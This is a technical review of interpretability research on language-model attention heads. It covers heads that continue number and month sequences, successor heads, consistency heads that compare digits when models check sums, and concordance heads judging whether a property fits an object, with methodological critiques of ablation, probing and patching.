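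Researchers also disagree about identical words. Migliarini found that "cat" does not attend to other copies of "cat", and Lan's group reported that words other than numbers did not attend to their own copies. Haskins and Adams (2025) used the same kind of prompt in *Distilled Circuits*, but they saw head 1.5 attend between repeated words such as "in". An ordered sequence never repeats a member, so it cannot show what the head does with two copies of the same number.

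Lan's group averaged all of its attention patterns over many prompts and presented them as heatmaps. A head that links members of a sequence moderately in every prompt can produce the same average as one that links them strongly in some prompts and not at all in others. A stronger test would compare the attention given to words of the same type with the attention given to other words at the same distance.

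### How much each head matters

Lan and colleagues removed each head from the pruned circuit and, separately, from the intact model. The table gives the drop in performance.

| Head | Numerals: circuit | Numerals: model | Number words: circuit | Number words: model | Months: circuit | Months: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 5% | 79% | 92% | 52% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 14% | 19% | 38% | not in circuit | 13% |
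| 4.4 | 33% | 13% | 34% | 52% | 73% | 54% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 47% | 45% | 62% | 45% | 47% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 9% | 28% | 30% | 43% | 44% |

Head 1.5 has no circuit figure for months because pruning had already removed it from that circuit. Removing it from the intact model lowered performance on months by 13%, so it contributes, but the model can stay above 80% without it. Detecting similar members is therefore not a necessary first step for months.

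The two ways of removing a head can give very different results. Removing head 9.1 reduced performance by 35% in the numeral circuit but only 9% in the intact model, probably because other components in the intact model can perform the same function. For number words, most heads mattered more in the intact model.

Head 0.1, the duplicate token head from the name task, matters more than head 1.5 in the circuits for numerals and number words. Lan's group suggested that it detects the repeated filler words, such as "born in". One problem is that the corrupted prompts repeat the same filler, so the average that replaces the head's output should still contain most of the signal about those repeats. Head 0.1 may also pass on information about which number is at each position, which the averaging would remove. A duplicate token head can attend to the current token as well as to its copies, so when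 a number has not occurred before, the head may mostly write information about that number. No one seems to have tested either explanation.

Haskins and Adams later repeated the numeral task on GPT-2 Small and found a circuit with the same main heads. Keeping only the circuit lowered the logit difference by 19%, and removing the circuit lowered it from 6.12 to −0.28. They used the data and some of the code from Lan's group, and their drops for heads 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 are within 0.01 percentage points of the original figures. Their study confirms that the result can be reproduced, but they did not test it on new prompts.

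### What an ablation can show about type

A drop in performance after removing head 1.5 does not reliably show that the model uses the head's detection of similar members, because the corrupted prompts change the members' values but keep their type.

Suppose that at the "5" in "2, 3, 4, 5", head 1.5 attends equally to the three earlier numerals and writes two numbers. The first is 1 if there are earlier words of the same type, and the second is the average of their values, so the head writes (1, 3). In the corrupted prompts, numerals still attend to earlier numerals, as the shuffled test showed, so the first number is still 1. If the random values are spread evenly from 1 to 12, the second averages 6.5. Mean ablation therefore replaces (1, 3) with (1, 6.5), which removes the information about the values but keeps the signal about type.

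If head 1.5 wrote only "an earlier numeral exists", ablating it would have no effect, even if later layers relied heavily on that signal. The drops of 28% and 19% must come from something else the head writes, such as which numerals came before. Type matching may still determine where the head gets this information, but the ablation cannot measure how much the matching contributes.

The same experiment is more informative about head 4.4. The random numerals are out of order, so the average contains little of any signal of order, and the ablation removes that signal along with the values. The 73% drop on months could therefore come from losing the order signal, the values or both.

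An earlier study, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023), shows how much this choice matters. It tested a smaller model, trained to imitate GPT-2, on lists of 30 consecutive numbers ("147 148 149 150" and so on). When Teplica replaced head outputs with those from lists of random numbers, head 2.4 appeared very important. When the replacements came from other lists of consecutive numbers, the same head had almost no effect. Both replacements change the values, but only the first removes the order. Head 2.4 therefore probably supplies the information that the numbers are in sequence.

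Haskins and Adams independently identified head 2.4 as DistilGPT2's counterpart to head 4.4. When they used random numerals as the corruption, removing the head lowered performance by 88%. They might have missed it if they had used other ordered sequences as the corruption instead.

Testing whether head 1.5 distinguishes numerals from number words would need prompts that change the type but keep the numbers the same, such as "Anne born in two. Chelsea born in three. Jeremy born in four. Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in". If the head does distinguish them, its attention from "5" to "four" should fall. Researchers could then replace only the head's keys with those from this prompt. Any change in the answer would have to come from where the head attends, because its value vectors would still come from the numerals. No test of this kind seems to have been published.

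### Probes for the proposed roles

Haskins and Adams used linear probes to test whether the label "similar member" fits head 1.5. A probe for the previous numeral reached 18% accuracy, and a probe for whether the token was a repeat reached 56.5%. They concluded that the head mainly encodes the previous numeral and detects similar members only as a secondary function.

The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because random guessing is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question with balanced classes but only about a tenth of the time with ten or so numerals. Both probes did somewhat better than guessing, but neither did well. They also leave the main claim about type untested, because tokens can be similar in the sense Lan's group uses without one repeating the other, as with "4" and "5".

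A more direct test would use a probe to predict from the head's output whether an earlier word of the same type exists, while controlling for position. Success would show that the head writes information about type, which the ablation cannot show, but it would not establish that later layers use that information.

Probes on ordered sequences also have a more general weakness. In a run of four consecutive numbers, any one member determines all the others. A probe that can identify "5" can learn to label it "4", "6" or "2, 3, 4, 5" equally well. This affects two further results from Haskins and Adams:

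- To test whether head 7.11 brings the sequence to the last token, they trained probes there to predict the full list of numerals. Accuracy rose from 8% in layer 5 to 41% in layer 6 and 70% in layer 7. The probe only needs one numeral to get the list right, and much of the rise comes before head 7.11.
- To test whether head 9.1 computes the next numeral, they trained probes to predict it. Accuracy rose from 29% in layer 7 to 75% in layer 8 and 94% in layer 9. A probe could achieve this by identifying the last numeral and learning which label goes with it.

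Haskins and Adams's patching experiments are better evidence. They ran the model on prompts with random numerals and, at the numeral positions, replaced the activations with those from ordered prompts. The improvement came from the attention heads of layer 4, and when they patched the queries and keys of single heads, it came mainly from 4.4 and 4.10. This supports the claim that where head 4.4 attends affects the answer. But patching the whole attention layer improved the logit difference by only 0.41, and the intact model's logit difference is about 6.1. The improvement is too small to support their description of the layer as solely responsible and sufficient for encoding the sequence.

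### Order, or one less

Head 4.4 might detect that a whole run of numbers is increasing, or it might only attend from each number to the number one below it. Both rules give the same attention pattern on "2, 3, 4, 5". Neither gives any attention on "8, 1, 4", because the list isn't increasing and 7, 0 and 3 don't occur in it. The shuffled test can therefore distinguish the two rules only if a shuffled list contains numbers that differ by one.

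Teplica's results for head 2.4 of DistilGPT2 favour the second rule. Each number attended to the number one below it, and somewhat less to the numbers 11, 21 or 31 below it. This held when the list was shuffled or other text separated the numbers. The head seems to compare values, and mostly their last digits, so in "3, 9, 4", "4" would attend to "3" even though the list is not increasing.

If head 4.4 works in the same way, "sequence member detection" describes its behaviour on ordered prompts, while its matching rule is closer to "one less than this". Its query-key matrix would then line up each number with its lower neighbour, like the rotation that makes each month attend to a neighbouring month. However, the two heads are in different models, and Haskins and Adams matched them by their attention patterns. Checking whether head 4.4 works in the same way would require repeating Teplica's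 test on it.

### Successor heads increment

Head 9.1 belongs to a different class. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, define a successor head by what it writes when it attends to an item. They take a token $t$, such as "Monday", pass its embedding through the first MLP and the head's OV circuit, and convert the result to logits:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ converts the result into logits. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. To count as a successor head, it must succeed on more than half of the tokens in eight groups, which include numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. The researchers found such heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

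The formula does not contain $W_Q$ or $W_K$, so a successor head can turn one item into the next without comparing two items. Gould, Ho and colleagues showed this directly in an earlier study of head 9.1. On the prompt "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", the head put only about 0.21 of its attention on the day and most of the rest on the start of the text. When the researchers forced all of its attention onto the day, the model's predictions improved. They also built a stripped-down version of the model for numbers up to 100 and again set the head's attention by hand. This version gave the right successor for 83 of the numbers.

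Lan's group used a slightly different measure: how often the next item is among the five tokens that the head raises most. Head 9.1 scored 87% on numerals and 91% on number words, while the average head scored about 3%. It did not produce month names; given "August", it raised "eighth" and "ninth". Yet removing the head lowered performance on months by more than 40%. The earlier study may explain this. It compared only the logits of the twelve months and found that head 9.1 ranked the right one first in 11 of 12 cases. The head seems to favour the next month over other months, but to raise tokens that are not months even more.

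### A shared code for value and type

A single head can increment numbers, days and months because their representations have a common structure. Gould and colleagues found that the output of the first MLP for an item is roughly a sum of two vectors,

$$\text{item} \approx v_{\text{index}} + v_{\text{domain}}$$

where the index is its place in the sequence and the domain is the sequence it belongs to. "February" is the index 2 plus the domain "month". When they combined the index of one token with the domain of another, the result decoded to the expected token for every held-out pair.

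Other features correspond to the last digit of an element's index, meaning its position in the sequence. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". Subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the successor head in Pythia-1.4B favour "eighth". Such edits worked in 89% of cases for numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, but only when the new digit was larger than the old one. They did not work for days or letters.

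This structure suggests how heads 1.5 and 4.4 could compute different kinds of similarity from the same input. If two items have indices $i$ and $j$ and domains $s$ and $t$, the attention score splits into

$$v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j + v_s^\top W_{QK} v_t + \text{mixed terms}$$

If the second term is large when $s = t$, a head would link items of the same type in any order, as head 1.5 does. If the first term is large when $i = j + 1$, a head would link each item to its predecessor, as head 4.4 seems to. Head 1.5 depends on the first MLP's output, which fits this account, but no one has measured these terms in either head.

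The account can also be tested by checking whether "4" attends to "March" as well as to "3", as it would if head 4.4 compared only indices. If "4" attends only to "3", the head must also compare domains.

### Two readings of MLP 9

Lan's group attributed most of the step from "5" to "6" to MLP 9. Removing this MLP from the intact model lowered performance by 71% on numerals and 84% on number words and months. They also used the logit lens, a method that converts the residual stream into logits partway through the model. The top prediction was the last member in the prompt after MLP 8 and the next member of the sequence after MLP 9 in 99.7% of the numeral prompts, 97% of the month prompts and 91% of the number-word prompts.

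Gould, Ho and colleagues interpreted the same MLP differently. In their experiments with days, it mainly lowered the logit of the day mentioned in the prompt, counteracting heads that copy that day. Both accounts fit the logit lens result, because "6" can overtake "5" either when its own logit rises or when the logit of "5" falls. The measure used by Lan's group can't distinguish them either, because it subtracts one logit from the other. Reporting the two logits separately would show which account is right.

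### Counterparts in Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues repeated the search in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads. They made a single backward sweep and used prompts containing only the sequence. The numerals stopped at 9 because the model splits "10" into two tokens. The circuits had 80 to 100 components each, and three heads were important in all of them.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
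|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| 16.0 | 27% | 14% | 14% |
| 20.17 | 57% | 40% | 27% |

Like head 4.4, head 5.25 links members of a sequence only when they are in order. It also linked members of sequences with larger steps, such as "2 4 6", so its rule can't just be "one less than this". For numbers with several digits, it usually linked the last digits, but in "200 300" it linked the "3" to the "2".

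Head 20.17 resembles head 9.1. At the last token, it attends to the last member of the sequence, and it promoted the next member in 33% of cases, compared with 0.5% for an average head. Head 16.0 may resemble head 7.11, but the researchers could not determine its role from its attention pattern. They did not report a counterpart to head 1.5. The corrupted prompts again kept the members' type, so the search could easily have missed a head that only signals that type.

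### Sums and word problems

Lan's group also argued that these circuits affect mathematical reasoning more widely. They removed all of the heads in one sequence circuit (about 80 to 90) from Llama-2-7B and tested the model on 50 prompts of each kind. For comparison, they removed 50 random sets of 100 heads. The table shows the share of prompts the model then got wrong.

| Prompts | Numeral heads | Number-word heads | Month heads | 100 random heads |
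|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences with steps of 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
| Sequences with steps of 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |
| One-digit addition | 62% | 46% | 92% | 16% |
| One-digit subtraction | 72% | 46% | 74% | 12% |

The researchers concluded that counting, addition and subtraction share circuits. The results show that the removed heads matter for arithmetic, but not that they do the same thing there. The pruning selected these heads because the model performs badly without them. Some probably do general work that almost any task requires, such as passing on the previous token. Random sets contain few such heads, and the researchers had also excluded the 16 heads common to all three circuits. A fairer comparison would remove a set of heads equally important for an unrelated task,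 such as identifying the indirect object. Testing the model on unrelated text without its sequence heads would also help.

Setting the heads' outputs to zero adds to the problem because it also removes their constant output, and with 80 or 90 heads the combined damage can be large. The researchers used this form of ablation because they had no obvious corrupted version of ordinary questions.

Removing only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 gives a more specific test. Lan's group used questions such as "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?", and kept the 43 that the intact model answered correctly. Without the three heads, the model got 16 of them (37%) wrong, compared with an average of 13% when three random heads were removed. On 41 questions about dates, the figures were 24% and 9%. Many of the new errors were small, such as answering September 12 instead of September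 14 when asked for the date 26 days after August 19. The group acknowledged that this evidence is weaker than their other results. The heads seem to contribute to such calculations, but the model answers most of the questions correctly without them.

### Other models

Later studies have found parts of this circuit in other models, but not all of it. Haskins and Adams found counterparts to heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 in DistilGPT2, but none to head 1.5. DistilGPT2 could still continue numerals, with a logit difference of 3.75, so a model can do the task without a similar-member head. On number words its logit difference was −1.64, meaning it gave a higher logit to repeating the last member than to the correct next one. In GPT-2 Small, removing head 1.5 from the intact model also lowers performance most on number words. The match may be a coincidence, since DistilGPT2 has half as many layers and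 differs in many other ways.

One head in BERT attends from each token to earlier copies of that token. It has been called a similar-member head, like head 1.5, but by the terms used here it is a duplicate token head, so the shared name is not evidence that BERT has a counterpart to head 1.5.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, where only the first two MLPs, and no attention heads, lowered performance by more than 20% when removed individually. The larger drops in Llama-2-7B came from removing heads from an already pruned circuit, so the two results are compatible.

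Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested sequence continuation in three models with about one billion active parameters each. Each prompt listed five days, months, ordinals or numbers without filler. In each model, Xu selected the five heads that best fitted an expected pattern, in which the last item attends to itself. Xu then compared the effect of removing these heads with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

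| Model | Accuracy before removal | Drop without the selected heads | Average drop without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 79% | 38 points | 21 points |
| OLMo 1B | 81% | 81 points | 58 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76% | 2 points | 21 points |

In OLMoE, the selected heads mattered less than random ones. In OLMo, all five selected heads were in the first layer, where removing almost any heads does great damage. Attention patterns were therefore a poor guide to which heads matter in these models. But the test provides little evidence about successor heads, because Gould and colleagues define them by their output, while Xu selected heads by their attention patterns.

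Removing previous-token heads had a clearer effect, a drop of 58 points in OLMoE and 28 in Pythia. In a list without filler, the previous token is also the previous member, so a head can link consecutive members by position alone. Such prompts cannot show whether a model also has heads that match members by type or value.

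## Heads that compare digits when a model checks a sum

A reader can find the mistake in the solution "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" either by adding 5 and 8 and comparing the result with 16, or by noticing that 16 and 13 differ, which takes no arithmetic. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that four small language models rely mainly on the second method, using attention heads that compare digits. The models were Qwen-2.5-1.5B, its mathematical variant Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

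### Prompts and circuits

Each prompt asks whether a piece of reasoning contains a mistake, gives a short word problem with its solution, and ends with "The above reasoning is". The model should continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers wrote eight templates and studied two types of error: a wrong result in the equation, as in the example above, and a wrong final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples".

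The prompts come in pairs. The "clean" prompt contains an error, because the behaviour under study is answering "invalid", and the "corrupted" prompt is the correct solution.

For each template, the researchers used edge attribution patching, which linearly estimates each connection's effect, to rank the connections at every token position on 5,000 pairs. They started with the top 100 and added 20 at a time until the circuit kept between 99% and 101% of the model's logit difference on another 1,000 pairs. This took 100 to 900 connections per template, less than 0.1% of the total.

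A circuit found with one template may depend on its wording, so the researchers kept only connections that several templates shared. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 245 connections appeared in at least five of the eight circuits for errors in the result. For errors in the final answer, 53 connections appeared in all eight. Both sets had a faithfulness of about 100%. Of the 53 connections, 49 are also in the larger set, and those 49 alone kept about 79% of the logit difference for one type of error and 83% for the other. In Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, the two sets shared 20 connections, which kept about 47%.

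Most of the connections are in the middle layers at the position of the final answer, where a model can first compare the two numbers. A smaller group runs through the MLPs of higher layers at the last token.

The faithfulness scores cover only pairs that the model judged correctly, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B fails on about 40% of pairs. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the 26-head circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small. It agreed with the full model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's wrong answers. A circuit of 6,498 connections, found with a variant of edge attribution patching, reproduced 41.7% of them. The arithmetic circuits may have the same weakness. Researchers could test this by checking whether the circuits accept the same wrong solutions as the full model.

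### Consistency heads

Qwen-2.5 has a separate token for each digit, so "13" is two tokens, "1" and "3". Bertolazzi's group averaged the attention of head 12.2 over 5,000 prompts of each kind and examined the attention between the digits of the result and those of the final answer.

| Result and final answer | First digits | Second digits |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 (correct) | High attention | High attention |
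| 16 and 13 | High attention | Low attention |
| 13 and 16 | High attention | Low attention |
| 16 and 16 (wrong twice) | High attention | High attention |

The head attends strongly between digits that agree, whether or not they are correct. The researchers call such heads consistency heads and found several in each model, in the lower to middle layers. They also found heads that instead attend strongly when the numbers differ.

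Every number in these positions lies between 10 and 19, so the first digits always agree and only the second digits test the head. It is therefore still fairly unclear whether the head compares digits in the same place or attends to any earlier copy of the current token, as the duplicate token heads of GPT-2 Small do. The solution "3 + 8 = 11. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" could distinguish these rules, because the "3" in the final answer matches an operand but not the result. A duplicate token head would attend to the operand. Llama-3.2 stores a number like 13 as one token, so its consistency heads compare whole numbers. Comparison by digit therefore seems to result from how the model splits up numbers.

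None of these rules involves addition. To reject "5 + 8 = 16" by itself, a model would need a mechanism that relates the result to the operands, such as the concordance heads that respond to sums like "18+5=23".

### The same error twice

If the models depend on consistency heads, they should accept a solution that repeats the same wrong result, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,000 pairs of wrong and right solutions per template. A pair counts as correct only if the model rejects the wrong solution and accepts the right one, so a model that always answers "valid" scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%.

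| Model | Error in the result | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The model that was nearly perfect when the numbers differed did worst when they matched. Weak arithmetic cannot explain this, because all four models gave the correct sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves.

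This is much better evidence than the attention patterns, because the prediction could easily have failed. But the prediction would also hold for any other mechanism that compares the two numbers without recalculating, so it does not show that the consistency heads are responsible.

### Patching six heads

To connect the models' mistakes to the consistency heads, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions that contain the same error twice and replaced the attention patterns of six of these heads with patterns from prompts that have an error only in the result. In those prompts, the second digits differ and get little attention. Accuracy rose significantly after the replacement. The same method worked in the other three models, with six heads in Llama-3.2-3B, five in Phi-3-Mini and only two in Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers also patched equal numbers of randomly chosen heads for comparison.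 They concluded that a few consistency heads can control a model's verdict.

The patch leaves the heads' value vectors alone, so it tests the effect of where they attend. However, the researchers also multiplied the new patterns by a factor $\alpha$:

$$A^h_{\text{wrong twice}} \leftarrow \alpha\, A^h_{\text{wrong once}}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 3.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and to between 3.1 and 3.4 for the others. Attention weights normally sum to one, but here they sum to more than three, so the heads write more strongly than the softmax allows. Some of the effect may come from this amplification, and multiplying the heads' original attention patterns by 3.1 would show how much.

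The random heads are also an imperfect control. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, all six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, but the random ones are spread from layer 1 to layer 27. Other heads from layers 12 and 13 would make a stricter comparison.

The higher accuracy doesn't mean that the patched model is better at checking sums, because the patch copies the pattern for "these digits differ" from another prompt and would probably make the model reject correct solutions too.

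### When the correct sum becomes readable

The models can add 5 and 8 but don't use the result. Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that it is computed too late. To find the circuits that compute the sum, they used prompts that stopped at "5 + 8 =" and corrupted versions with other operands, such as "3 + 9 =". In all four models, these circuits were mostly in higher layers than the consistency heads.

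A head in layer 12 reads the output of layer 11 at each earlier position. If the model doesn't work out "13" at the equation until layer 22, that head can't use it, even though the equation comes before the final answer in the text.

To check the timing, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct sum from the residual stream at each layer and at several positions. All the training examples contained the same error twice, so a probe could not succeed by reading the number written in the prompt. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. The other models gave similar results, but in Phi-3-Mini the probes were already fairly accurate in the middle layers. Phi-3-Mini also detects repeated errors more often than the other three models, as one would expect if timing is the problem, but four models are too few to establish a connection.

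A linear probe can, however, do this kind of addition itself. Suppose the residual stream contains the operands $a$ and $b$ as plain numbers. The probe could give each possible sum $c$ the score

$$2c(a+b) - c^2 = (a+b)^2 - (a+b-c)^2$$

The left side is linear in $a$ and $b$, and the right side is highest when $c = a+b$. For 5 and 8, the candidate 13 scores 169 and the candidate 16 scores 160. So a successful probe in layer 22 doesn't prove that the model has stored the sum there, though the computation circuits are separate evidence that it has.

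*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tests whether probes do the addition themselves, using sums of three-digit numbers given to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. At layer 5, probes could already read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could predict the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy only in deep layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded earlier. The researchers suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum.

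A probe can also fail when the information is present in a form it can't read. In Gemma, a probe that predicted the digit as a single number did poorly in every layer, but probes that scored each digit separately or read the digit as an angle on a circle did well. The middle layers in Bertolazzi's study could likewise contain the sum in a form that the linear probe missed.

### Moving the result to an earlier layer

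If the model computes the sum too late for the consistency heads to use it, supplying it earlier should help. The researchers took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's residual stream in layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. A model uses the state at each token to predict the next one, so at the "1" of "16", the upper layers should contain the model's own prediction, "3". Adding this state at the written "6" makes the prediction available early enough for these heads to read.

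Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the result alone did not fall much. Similar additions brought large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini. The gain in Llama-3.2-3B was smaller, which the researchers attributed to the simplicity of their method.

The probe and this patch support each other. The probe indicates when the sum becomes available, and the patch shows that the model can use information from layer 22 if it arrives sooner. But the patch moves the entire state, which holds more information than a single digit. A better control would add a state from another equation in which the model is about to predict "6". If the digit is what matters, the model should go back to accepting "16". The researchers did not report whether the consistency heads' attention changed after the addition, so the improved verdicts may depend on other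 components.

Timing also can't be the whole explanation. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, and heads in the last few could read the finished sum at the equation and compare it with the final answer. Sun and colleagues trained probes on the upper layers of Gemma 2 2B that predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's sum would be wrong, so those layers contain enough information for such a check. Yet the model still gave the wrong answers. When the researchers used a probe to flag wrong steps in word problems and had the model redo them, it corrected at most 11.8% of them.

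Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a probe on Qwen2.5-3B that gave a wrong piece of written reasoning a higher error score than a correct one about 95% of the time. But when they replaced hidden states with those from a correct attempt, accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and an equal mix of the two states reduced it to 0%. They concluded that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal. That conclusion is too strong, because a state from another text also carries much information that doesn't fit the new one, which could itself ruin the output. Subtracting only the error direction left the 3B model's accuracy at 65% and raised a 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Bertolazzi and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by moving a state within the same prompt.

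### Larger models and written reasoning

Bertolazzi and colleagues limit their explanation to smaller models, and they tested only sums of two single-digit numbers. Their circuits may lack relevant connections because edge attribution patching is an approximation. No one seems to have examined a large model's heads in the test where the same error appears twice. Larger models may well do better, since *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before they answer, locate mistakes much more accurately than GPT-4 models without that training.

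Written reasoning can avoid the timing problem. Once a model has written "13", the result from its upper layers is a token that every later position can read from the first layer on. A matching head can then compare it with another number in the text.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to combine numbers such as 20, 14 and 40 into a target such as 28. The model writes out successive attempts and marks each one "this works" or "not 28". When an attempt succeeded, 33 of the model's 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target in the prompt. The researchers call these previous-token heads, but they are closer to duplicate token heads because they attend to an earlier occurrence of the current number. Switching off three of them, all in layer 17, made the model reject correct solutions and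 continue searching in nearly all of 300 test cases.

These heads are necessary for the check, but the evidence that they match numbers is weaker. The researchers selected them using only successful attempts, so a head that always attends to the target would also qualify. The check compares two written numbers, so a miscalculation that happened to give "28" would presumably pass.

Switching off 351 of the 1,920 heads in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, had a less lasting effect. The model usually rejected the correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Lee's group took this as a sign of a larger checking circuit.

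Reasoning models can also recover from a wrong sum without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On a set of school-level word problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in less than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%.

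Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. They found a direction in the activations that separates these runs from ordinary ones, and adding it made the models better at finding mistakes. They did not examine individual heads. They also argue that the models do not just solve the problem again, because the recoveries continued when the question was hidden. But the operands may still be present in the reasoning, so a model could redo the faulty sum while writing its final answer. That would also explain why the models recover much less often from their own mistakes, which they would be likely to repeat. Without inserted errors, the 8B model's reasoning was wrong but its answer was right in 1.9% of problems, and both were wrong in 15.6%.

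Two other studies looked for heads that carry a general signal of correctness. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that this signal can be read from several heads, but only a few of them affect the answer. In *ChainSearch* (2026), changing the output of selected heads along a direction associated with correctness fixed at most 5 of 256 problems and brought no reliable improvement.

Some error detection can't depend on matching numbers. A factual question contains no second copy of the answer to compare, so the model has to judge whether the answer fits the question. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B factual questions, then had it judge its own answers. It approved 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the line break after the answer predicted these verdicts better than the model's stated confidence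 did. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break recovered the model's ability to detect errors.

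## Heads that judge whether two items fit together

To answer the question "The color of a banana is yellow?", a model has to detect that "yellow" fits "banana" as a description, even though the two words refer to different kinds of thing. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Their prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer, and the model said "Yes" for "yellow" and "No" when "red" replaced it.

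### From the banana to the verdict

The researchers expected the model to first work out the color of a banana and then compare it with the color in the prompt. They found no clear evidence of this, so they traced the two answers back through the model's features.

The answer "Yes" depended on features for correct answers, which received input from a feature for "plausible properties of things". The answer "No" depended on features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for "discordant statements". Each of these features was active in only one of the two prompts.

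Both chains led back to the "banana" token. The inputs from there were mostly generic, such as a feature for "nouns after descriptors", along with some features for bananas. These inputs could not explain why one prompt produced a "plausible" verdict and the other a "discordant" one. "Banana" comes before the color, and the model has no access to later tokens when it processes "banana", so the activations there are identical in both prompts.

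With "yellow", the information came through a set of heads that Kamath's group call concordance heads, while with "red" it came through a different set, which they call discordance heads. QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, showed what determined each head's attention from the color to "banana".

| | "Yellow" in the prompt | "Red" in the prompt |
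|---|---|---|
| Effect of the color–banana pair on the concordance heads' score | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Effect of the same pair on the discordance heads' score | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Verdict feature that becomes active | "Plausible properties of things" | "Discordant statements" |
| Answer | "Yes" | "No" |

These heads use their OV circuits differently from induction heads, which copy what they attend to. When a concordance head attends from the color to "banana", it adds

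$$A \cdot W_O W_V\, x_{\text{banana}}$$

to the residual stream at the color, where $A$ is the attention weight. Since $x_{\text{banana}}$ is the same in both prompts, only $A$ can change. If a head puts 0.60 of its attention on "banana" for "yellow" and 0.05 for "red", it writes the same vector in both cases, but twelve times as strongly for "yellow". The vector itself can therefore be a fixed message that the property fits, which would explain why generic noun features are enough to produce it. Kamath and colleagues do not yet know exactly which parts of the noun's representation the OV circuit turns into a verdict.

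### How "yellow" could match "banana"

The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. The interactions between pairs of features show the same tendency, but the eigenvalues are a separate check because they do not depend on which features an autoencoder has found. O'Desky found that the symmetric part of the matrix has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in every head, but this does not rule out the tendency in the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ itself.

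A concordance head may match "yellow" with "banana" by comparing the same property in both tokens. Earlier layers could add a banana's typical properties, including its color, to the "banana" token, and the head could then match that color with the word "yellow". Alternatively, $W_{QK}$ could align a direction for "yellow" with an unrelated direction for "banana". The positive lean of the eigenvalues makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, but the eigenvalues describe the whole matrix and may not apply to this pair.

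### Swapping the color in the query

To test the circuit, Kamath and colleagues reused the prompt with "yellow" and changed only what the concordance and discordance heads used to compute their queries. They weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature. Moderate changes were enough to make the concordance heads attend less from "yellow" to "banana", make the discordance heads attend more, and change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

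This is good evidence that the answer depends on where these heads attend. The word "yellow" was still in the prompt, and other heads could still read it. If the model also compares the colors by some other route, that route was too weak to preserve the "Yes". However, the published test covers only one fruit and two colors. A useful further test would replace "yellow" with another property that fits, such as "curved". The answer should stay "Yes" if the heads respond to fit, but it might change if any disturbance of the query is enough to produce a "No".

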